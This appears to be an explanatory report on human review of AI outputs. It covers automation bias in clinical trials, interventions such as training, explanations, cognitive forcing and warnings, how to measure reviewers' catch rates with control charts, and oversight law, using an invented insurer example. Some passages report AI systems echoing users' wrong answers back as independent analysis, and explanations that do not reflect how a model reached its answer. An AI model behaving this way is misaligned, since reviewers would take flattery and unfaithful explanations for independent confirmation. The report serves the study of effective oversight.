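Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of automation bias in the records of two Chinese hospitals. Their trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own.

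The researchers then trained a program to identify which of the doctors' notes were about patients who had used the chatbot. Its F1 score was 0.57, about what tossing a coin would achieve with this mix of notes. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

The result is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying in this setting, but copying was difficult. The researchers had doctors read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from pasting it into their notes. Many notes also lacked a history, a diagnosis or a list of tests, and the comparison would miss any influence on a decision that nobody wrote down. Although a program found no difference among 876 notes, there could still be a small one, or one confined to a few patients.

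The reports also seem to have had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. The notes that could be compared with the reports mostly agreed with them. This could be because doctors followed good advice or because they reached the same conclusions on their own.

Over-reliance would show only where the chatbot was wrong, and the trial had no set of known errors. A specialist who accepted one mistaken diagnosis in 50 would barely change the pattern of the notes. To detect this, the researchers would have needed to identify the mistaken reports independently and check what each specialist decided for those patients.

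## Whether training and interface changes raise the catch rate

Suppose a known-error test shows that the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of wrong drafts. If training or a better screen would raise that figure, the office has reason to redesign the review step; otherwise, it needs another safeguard. Regulators also have a stake in whether review can be improved, since the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

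Interface designers argue that reviewers miss errors largely because of how software presents its answers. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, accept that vigilance is unreliable but suggest design strategies to strengthen it. Others would rather depend less on the reviewer. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a proposal by a scholar, Price, that regulators test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight and that experts audit random samples once it is in use. This works only if the AI is accurate enough without a reviewer, and an audit finds an error after someone has received it.

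### Training

AI-literacy training teaches people what AI systems can do and how they fail. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends it because many users don't know how an AI's output could be flawed. For example, a model's explanation of its answer may not match how it reached that answer.

Results on training are mixed so far. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but cites a 2025 preprint in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and how to write prompts. The chatbot then repeated users' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, though users' errors still spread into its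 answers. A claims handler who receives finished drafts writes no prompts, so she would miss most of that benefit.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even after training. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training made the drop smaller.

Doctors tried similar training before language models existed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors diagnosed written cases more accurately. It also covers a study in which such training did not reduce medical students' errors.

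Training reviewers in the subject may help more than training them about AI. In the emissions-table experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed most of the figures that broke an accounting rule, and a course on language models would not have taught them the rule. If the insurer's handlers keep missing a flood exclusion, an hour of training on flood exclusions would probably help them more than an hour on AI.

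### Explanations

Developers add explanations to AI output so reviewers have something to check. A claims draft might name the exclusion it relies on and link to the clause, so the handler reads one paragraph instead of the whole policy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, totaling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

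The two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* are consistent with this. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, tasks in which a good explanation makes an answer easy to verify. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most. Partial explanations, meant to make people think harder, also helped, but less.

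A fluent explanation can mislead readers who lack the knowledge to judge it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. With explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

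The effect of an explanation also varies with its form and between reviewers. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse.

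For the insurer, a link to the clause should help handlers catch drafts that misread the policy, but not drafts that overlook an exclusion, because those drafts contain no link to the exclusion.

### A first judgement before the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think about a case before accepting an answer. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before anyone applied the idea to AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made the early case for using it to reduce over-reliance on AI.

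In the study, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In two versions of the task, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. In the three forcing versions, participants saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button to request it.

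| When the AI was wrong, participants | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The forcing column combines all three versions, which didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making a first judgement works better than waiting 30 seconds.

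Across all the meals, participants picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). They did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they probably did slightly worse with it when the AI was right. The rounded averages imply that in those cases they chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. That gap could be due to chance, but it would matter in an office where only 5% of drafts are wrong. If the effects were the same there, handlers reviewing 2,000 drafts would decide 19 more of the 100 wrong ones correctly, but make the wrong decision on about 95 more of the 1,900 correct ones.

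Participants also tended to over-rely less on the AI in the versions they liked and trusted less. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the commentator Riva suggests that professionals in fields such as healthcare may tolerate systems that demand this kind of effort, but that people making routine decisions usually abandon them. Checking 100 claims a day seems closer to routine work.

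Later experiments had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before seeing its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these reduced over-reliance less. Asking both kinds may have been no better than asking neither.

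The most discouraging result comes from a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), whose main figures Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

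Requiring some of the physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve their performance. In the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, chance could explain much of the difference, so the figures are better evidence that the requirement didn't help than that it did harm.

The final block was also unusual because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. A physician who committed to an answer based on a misleading cue may then have defended it. More generally, a first judgement protects a reviewer only if she can judge the case reasonably well without the AI. Neely adds that the trial tested one skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the physicians were still in training, and that AI systems seldom fail so abruptly. Even so, an office should not rely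 on its reviewers to notice when a model deteriorates.

### Whether the AI's answer comes first or second

The skin-condition study also varied when people saw the AI's answer. According to Columbia DBMI, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before making their own judgement. Even physicians did this, especially when the answer came with an explanation.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians scored 85% overall when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. Neither order had a clear advantage in overall scores. The difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large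 enough to detect a difference of about 10. On final diagnoses and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9% better.

These results are consistent with the skin-condition study. In that study, the AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians it assisted, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial averaged scores across good and bad advice and did not measure how often clinicians caught the AI's errors.

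The AI also tended to repeat what clinicians had told it. The researchers examined 29 cases from each group. When clinicians went first and entered their answers into the system, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An office that asks handlers to decide first should therefore have the AI write its draft without seeing their decision. Otherwise, a handler may mistake the AI's repetition of her own error for confirmation.

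People who can reach the right answer on their own may still abandon it when a model gives a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right without help and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

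Deciding first takes 12 minutes a claim, so the office could do it for only 150 drafts a day. It is therefore realistic only for exceptions or a small group of high-risk claims.

### Warnings on doubtful cases

Warning reviewers about the drafts that need more attention takes less time than making them decide every case twice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. In the meal experiment, however, showing the AI's confidence on doubtful cases worked no better than showing an explanation alone.

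Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The warning combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three AI models. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

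The result is encouraging because the comparison was randomised and the graders didn't know who had seen the warnings. But every physician in the treatment group got both the reminder and the traffic light, so we can't tell which one worked. The score also covers all six cases, so some of the gain could have come from physicians following good advice more readily, which is useful but doesn't raise the catch rate.

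The traffic light helps only if the rating models detect the error. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was to turn red when the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and green only when the average reached 100%. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, from the model family that had generated the recommendations. Models may detect errors that a researcher has inserted more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all the models make the same mistake, the reviewer may see a green light on a wrong answer.

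Warnings can lower the catch rate if they miss too many errors. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of errors without warnings. With warnings, they catch 85% of the errors on flagged drafts but only 30% on the others, because they relax when they see no flag. If the warnings flag 80 of 100 wrong drafts, reviewers catch 68 of those and 6 of the other 20, or 74 in all. If a new type of error appears and the warnings flag only 30 of 100, reviewers catch about 47, fewer than the 60 they would catch without warnings. At these invented rates, warnings raise the catch rate only if they flag more than about 55% of the errors.

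### Accountability and pay

Managers can also try to make reviewers care more about the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to influence automation bias. There is less support for paying bonuses, which made no difference in the emissions-table experiment. Buçinca and colleagues promised a bonus to the best performer in each batch, but participants still followed much of the wrong advice.

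Incentives may mainly change how readily reviewers object, and they can't supply evidence or knowledge that reviewers lack. A handler who expects blame for every missed error may therefore reject more correct drafts as well as more faulty ones. If the office holds people accountable, it should count both missed errors and wrongly rejected drafts.

### How to test a remedy

An office can test a training or interface change by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without it and giving both groups drafts from the same pool, including some with known errors. If the change has two parts, the office can compare four groups (neither part, each part alone, and both) to find out which part works. Small pilots can easily miss a useful gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, the office needs about 350 independent judgements of wrong drafts in each group,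 and more if each reviewer judges several.

The evaluator should measure the catch rate, the false-correction rate, the review time and the exception load together. The invented figures below show what could happen if the office made its handlers answer a question about the policy before approving a draft.

| | Catch rate (*h*) | False-correction rate (*f*) | Seconds per draft | Drafts reviewed in 30 hours | Wrong decisions sent out |
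|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 4% | 54 | 2,000 | 116 |
| First week | 75% | 3% | 90 | 1,200 | 89 |
| Eighth week | 64% | 4% | 72 | 1,500 | 109 |

The last column includes errors in drafts that nobody had time to review, assuming that handlers review a random selection. In the first week, more of the AI's errors reach customers than before (55 a day instead of 40), despite the higher catch rate, because 800 drafts go out unread. The total number of wrong decisions still falls, but only because handlers make about 34 correct drafts wrong instead of 76. By the eighth week, handlers have learned to answer the question without much thought. The total is still lower than before the change, but higher than the 100 wrong decisions that would result from sending out every draft without review.

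The published trials were too short to show whether this kind of decline happens. Participants in the meal experiment finished in about 15 minutes, and the clinicians in the order-of-advice trial worked for up to an hour. The trial with traffic lights was planned as a single session of about 75 minutes, according to its registration. An office should therefore repeat its test after several weeks of normal use, with errors that reviewers haven't seen before.

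It should also report results for each type of error. If handlers still miss most wrongly applied flood exclusions after training on the clause and with a direct link to it, another reminder to be careful is unlikely to help. Sending every flood claim to a specialist would be a better use of the office's time, provided the specialist has time to check them and does better on the same test.

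## When the measures show that a process is controlled

Once the insurer has measured its catch rate, correction times and backlog, it has to decide whether together they show that the process is controlled. Statisticians, auditors and lawyers each mean something different by control, and a process can pass one of their tests while failing another.

### Three meanings of control

In statistics, a process is in control if its results vary no more than chance would explain, even if those results are poor. For example, a team that approved every exception unread would have a catch rate of 0% every week, and a control chart would not flag it.

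To an auditor, a control is a safeguard, such as a second signature on a large payment. Auditors check whether it is well designed, meaning that it would stop the errors it targets if people carried it out properly, and whether it operates, meaning that people did carry it out properly throughout the period. If the auditor tests operation by looking for a handler's sign-off on every exception, the insurer could pass even in a week when handlers missed most of the errors, whereas deciding a sample of the claims again would reveal the problem.

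In law, control depends on a person who understands the AI's output and can override it. The insurer's handlers may have the training and authority to reject any draft and still miss 40% of the wrong ones. Conversely, a second AI system that corrected the first might keep the residual error rate low and steady even if nobody in the office could intervene in a claim.

The idea of a controlled process, one whose residual error rate is known and limited, comes from statistics and audit. Meeting this definition doesn't guarantee control in the legal sense, so the office has to check that separately.

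### Combining the insurer's figures

In the office's exceptions-only arrangement, a filter sends reviewers 160 drafts a day, of which 80 are wrong, and leaves another 20 wrong drafts unflagged. Suppose reviewers do as well on these exceptions as in the known-error test, where they caught 60% of wrong drafts and spoiled 4% of right ones. The second column shows what happens if overload cuts the catch rate to 40%.

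| | *h* = 60% | *h* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts that the filter did not flag | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts flagged but missed by reviewers | 32 | 48 |
| Right drafts spoiled by reviewers | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong decisions in all | 55 | 71 |
| Residual error rate | 2.8% | 3.6% |

In general, if the filter flags a share *g* of the wrong drafts and a share *b* of the right ones, then

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *gh*) + (1 − *e*)*bf*.

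Here *g* is 80%, so the filter and the reviewers together catch 48% of the AI's errors (0.80 × 0.60).

When handlers reviewed every draft instead of only some, they caught 60 of the AI's errors a day instead of 48, but 116 wrong decisions went out instead of 55. More went out because handlers sometimes introduce errors into correct drafts, and under full review they saw far more of those. They spoiled 76 of the 1,900 correct drafts they saw, compared with about three of 80 under partial review.

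The table also separates the auditor's two questions. The 20 unflagged errors concern the design of the process, since no reviewer ever sees them, and the other 35 concern its operation. Better reviewers alone could not bring the residual error rate below 1%, because even perfect ones would leave those 20.

The office should run the known-error test on exceptions too before anyone relies on this sum, because it measured the 60% catch rate on ordinary drafts. Handlers have 12 minutes for an exception and know that the filter flagged it, so they may well catch more errors. But the flagged drafts could also be harder to check.

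The total of 55 assumes that handlers decide all 160 exceptions, but they have time for only 150, so ten more claims join the backlog each day. About five of those ten drafts are wrong, but they haven't reached a customer yet, so only about 53 wrong decisions go out and the residual error rate falls to 2.7%. An office with a limit of 3% would meet it every day while its queue kept growing. It also needs a limit on how long customers wait. Otherwise, pressure to clear the queue may lower the catch rate towards the figure in the right-hand column, where 16 more decisions a day are wrong.

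The 55 errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose ten are wrongful refusals and 45 are small mistakes in a sum, and the office judges one wrongful refusal to be as harmful as 20 small mistakes. The total harm, measured in small mistakes, is (10 × 20) + 45 = 245. If a new filter cuts the number of wrong decisions to 45, but 15 of them are wrongful refusals, the error rate falls by nearly a fifth while the total harm rises by about a third, to 330.

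People will disagree about the weight of 20, but they don't have to settle it here, because the new filter does more harm at any weight above three. Trying several weights is more informative than defending one. The office should still report the refusals as a separate count, so that someone who rejects the weights can see what happened.

### A control chart for the catch rate

The catch rate will vary from week to week even if reviewers never change, so the office needs a way to tell a real decline from chance variation. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s for making telephone equipment, plots each week's result between an upper and a lower limit. When a result falls outside the limits, someone looks for a cause.

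The limits usually lie three standard errors, or "three sigma", either side of the average. For a catch rate measured on *n* known errors, they are

*h* ± 3√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*).

With 50 known errors a week and an average catch rate of 60%, one standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/50), or 6.9 percentage points. The limits are about 39% and 81%, so a week in which reviewers catch only 22 or 23 of the 50 errors (about 45%) does not trigger an alarm.

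The wide limits keep false alarms to about one week in 450 when nothing changes, so people have reason to take an alarm seriously. But they also make the chart slow to detect real declines. If the true catch rate drops to 40%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is about 45%. If it drops to 50%, the chance is only 6%, and the office would wait about 17 weeks on average for an alarm. With eight more errors getting through each day, the office would make roughly 670 extra wrong decisions before the first alarm.

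More known errors would narrow the limits, but slowly, because halving the distance between them takes four times as many errors. Raising the lower limit to 45% would take nearly 100 a week, and 200 a week would bring the limits to about 50% and 70%. At 12 minutes each, the current 50 test exceptions use ten of the office's 150 staff hours a week, and 200 would use 40. The office is already ten hours a week short, so a large test could cause the overload it was meant to detect.

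Adding up four weeks' results also gives 200 errors, with no extra effort. Four weeks in a row at 45% would together fall below the lower limit of 50%, although no single week would raise an alarm. However, earlier good results can mask a sudden collapse for a few weeks. Keeping both a weekly and a four-weekly chart deals with that, but causes slightly more false alarms.

The formula also assumes that the 50 answers are independent. If they cluster by handler or type of error, the results will vary more than the formula predicts and cause more false alarms. Before relying on the chart, the office can record the catch rate for perhaps 20 ordinary weeks and compare the actual spread with the calculated one.

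### Setting the limits before the study

The limits on the chart describe how the process normally behaves. The office has to decide separately whether that behaviour is good enough, by asking how many wrong decisions its customers should have to bear.

Suppose it decides on 3%, or 60 wrong decisions a day. The filter's misses and the spoiled drafts account for 23, so reviewers can miss at most 37 of the 80 wrong drafts they see. They must therefore catch at least 54%, but the weekly chart raises an alarm only when the catch rate falls below 39%. The process could exceed its limit for months without an alarm and still be in control in the statistical sense.

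Working this out in advance also shows how large the study has to be. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 known errors, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the true rate could be well below 54%. Ruling out rates below 54% with the same observed 60% would take a sample of about 260 independent errors, or just over five weeks of testing.

Measuring the errors that the filter misses requires a separate sample. If a senior handler decides 600 unflagged drafts again and finds seven wrong, the best estimate is 21 such errors a day, but the interval runs from about nine to 44. At the upper end, the office would be sending out 79 wrong decisions a day, far over its limit, even if reviewers performed exactly as expected. Checking those 600 claims takes 120 hours, which makes it tempting to skip them and test only the reviewers.

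If the office chooses its limit after seeing the results, it can always choose one that it passes. For example, an office that has just measured 2.8% could decide that 3% is a reasonable limit. The limits on the chart can also shift to fit the results. If the catch rate sinks to 50% and someone recalculates the average from the recent weeks, the lower limit drops to 29%, and a week at 35% no longer counts as unusual. The office should keep the old limits until it has found the cause of a decline and decided what to do about it.

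It should also make someone responsible for the process by writing down beforehand who acts on an alarm and what that person may do, such as sending a type of claim back to manual handling.

### Reading the results together

Some combinations of results are easy to misread if each measure goes to a different manager.

| Results | What they support | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Few edits, low catch rate | Reviewers accept wrong drafts, so the low edit count is not evidence of good drafts | Whether reviewers opened the policy, and which types of error they missed |
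| High catch rate, growing backlog | Reviewers check well, but the office has too little time for the volume | Handling time, the age of the oldest item, and the catch rate in a busy week |
| Good average catch rate, one group of reviewers shut out | Review protects most claims, but not the ones that group handles | Which evidence the group cannot reach, and which of its past decisions need a second look |
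| Steady catch rate, more wrong decisions | The AI system or the filter has probably got worse, not the reviewers | The AI's error rate, and a random sample of unflagged drafts |
| Higher catch rate, more false corrections | Reviewers object more readily, but may be no better at recognising errors | *d′*, and the harm done by each kind of mistake |

A process can stay within its error limit even when reviewers have a low catch rate. If only 0.5% of drafts were wrong and reviewers missed 60% of them, the missed errors would be 0.3% of all decisions. That is well within a 3% limit, as long as reviewers introduced errors into few correct drafts. The error rate would be low mainly because of the AI system, with little contribution from reviewers, so the office should focus on detecting changes in the AI.

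The second pattern, in which handlers check carefully but fall behind, tends not to last. Eventually they will get more colleagues, fewer exceptions or a request to hurry. If they are asked to hurry, the catch rate measured before the request is out of date.

The overall figure can stay within the limit indefinitely even when the tool excludes someone, such as the blind reviewer who cannot read the scanned policies. Applying the limit to the claims each group handles, as well as to the total, would reveal this in groups large enough for a percentage to be meaningful.

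### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 wording, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the systems work, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

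Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It cited delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The listed uses include pricing life and health insurance but not handling household claims, so the insurer's drafting tool is probably outside both articles.

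The one number in Article 14 applies to some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the rule sets no minimum for how many false matches they catch. The July amendment also rewrote the Act's duty on AI literacy but did not postpone it. Under the amended text, organisations must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any specific level.

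Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and each requires safeguards. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August for automatically suspending and removing drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud. Uber has appealed. The case concerned decisions made without a person, so it offers little guidance on how good human review has to be.

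In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may make significant decisions this way in more circumstances than before, but it must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, as a decision on a claim for medical costs abroad often would.

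The Act does not define "meaningful", though it allows the government to specify by regulation which cases count. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which is to inform a statutory code. That code was still to come in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

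Older guidance is more specific about the reviewer. In a 2019 post, the ICO asks that reviewers be actively involved and have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

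Routine agreement with the AI is as ambiguous as a low override rate, so the second half of the condition matters more. The rate at which reviewers catch known errors, together with a recording of them opening the policy, would be good evidence that they are actually assessing the outputs.

None of these texts sets a minimum catch rate, a maximum residual error rate or a minimum review time. An insurer could satisfy them with reviewers who miss 40% of errors, provided those reviewers have real authority and use it. There is good reason not to write one number into law, because an error rate that is tolerable for spoiled food would be unacceptable for cancer screening. But without a legal limit, each organisation sets its own, and the texts don't require it to be strict.

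The exceptions-only arrangement has legal consequences whatever its error rate, because nobody reviews the 1,840 drafts a day that the filter leaves alone, so 92% of the office's decisions involve no person. Refusing to pay for a damaged house would probably count as a significant decision, but refusing £40 for spoiled food may not. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* accepts that employers who are hiring may choose between involving people consistently and deciding automatically with the safeguards in place. By the same reasoning, the insurer could keep its filter if it offered customers a human review of the automated decisions and had enough staff to provide it.

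### Whether oversight rules rest on abilities that people lack

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that rules of this kind do harm. He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies also make faulty or contested algorithms look safe, which helps governments adopt them. When an algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

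The natural reply is that reviewers only have to remove more errors than they add. In the exceptions-only example, they remove 48 errors a day and add about three. Green's position allows for this, since he accepts that oversight can improve and wants agencies to test it before they rely on it. So the disagreement is more about what to assume when nobody has measured review than about whether it can ever work.

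The experiments mostly support Green on that question. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial did not volunteer that their AI had deteriorated, and raters who saw a model's wrong answers did much worse on those items than raters working alone. But "unable" is too strong as a general claim. The radiologists who read planted mammograms during their ordinary work still found 70% of the cancers, although such cases were very rare. The insurer's figures are invented and prove nothing about real offices, but they show that the same catch rate can help when reviewers see only exceptions and do harm when they see everything.

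Some of what looks like inability may be a shortage of time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. An organisation can fix a shortage of time by hiring people or sending overseers fewer cases, but it could not fix a limit in human attention itself that way. Measuring the catch rate at two levels of load would help to distinguish these explanations.

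In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He gives no figures in the article, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, a test before launch will overstate how well reviewers catch errors later. Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure. Giving reviewers known errors each week would test this.

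Green's worry about legitimacy is harder to answer with measurements, because a catch rate doesn't test whether the AI's task is legitimate. Suppose the insurer's rules for spotting fraud lead the AI to refuse honest claims from one part of town, and senior handlers apply the same rules when they prepare the answer key. Those refusals then count as correct, so reviewers lose no marks for accepting them and the process looks controlled. People outside the review team, including some who speak for customers, would have to question the rules.

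A falling error count also doesn't show that the AI was worth adopting. If handlers working without drafts made 40 wrong decisions in 2,000, a process that sends out 55 would be less accurate than the one it replaced, even if review had greatly improved the AI's output. The office might still prefer the new process, since deciding 2,000 claims by hand takes far more than 30 hours a day, but it should then state that it is accepting more errors to save staff time.

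Measurement makes it harder for an insurer to shift the blame to its handlers. An insurer that has never tested them can tell a customer that a handler made a mistake. But if it knows that handlers miss 40% of wrong drafts under its time limit and keeps running the process that way, a handler's miss is mostly the insurer's responsibility.
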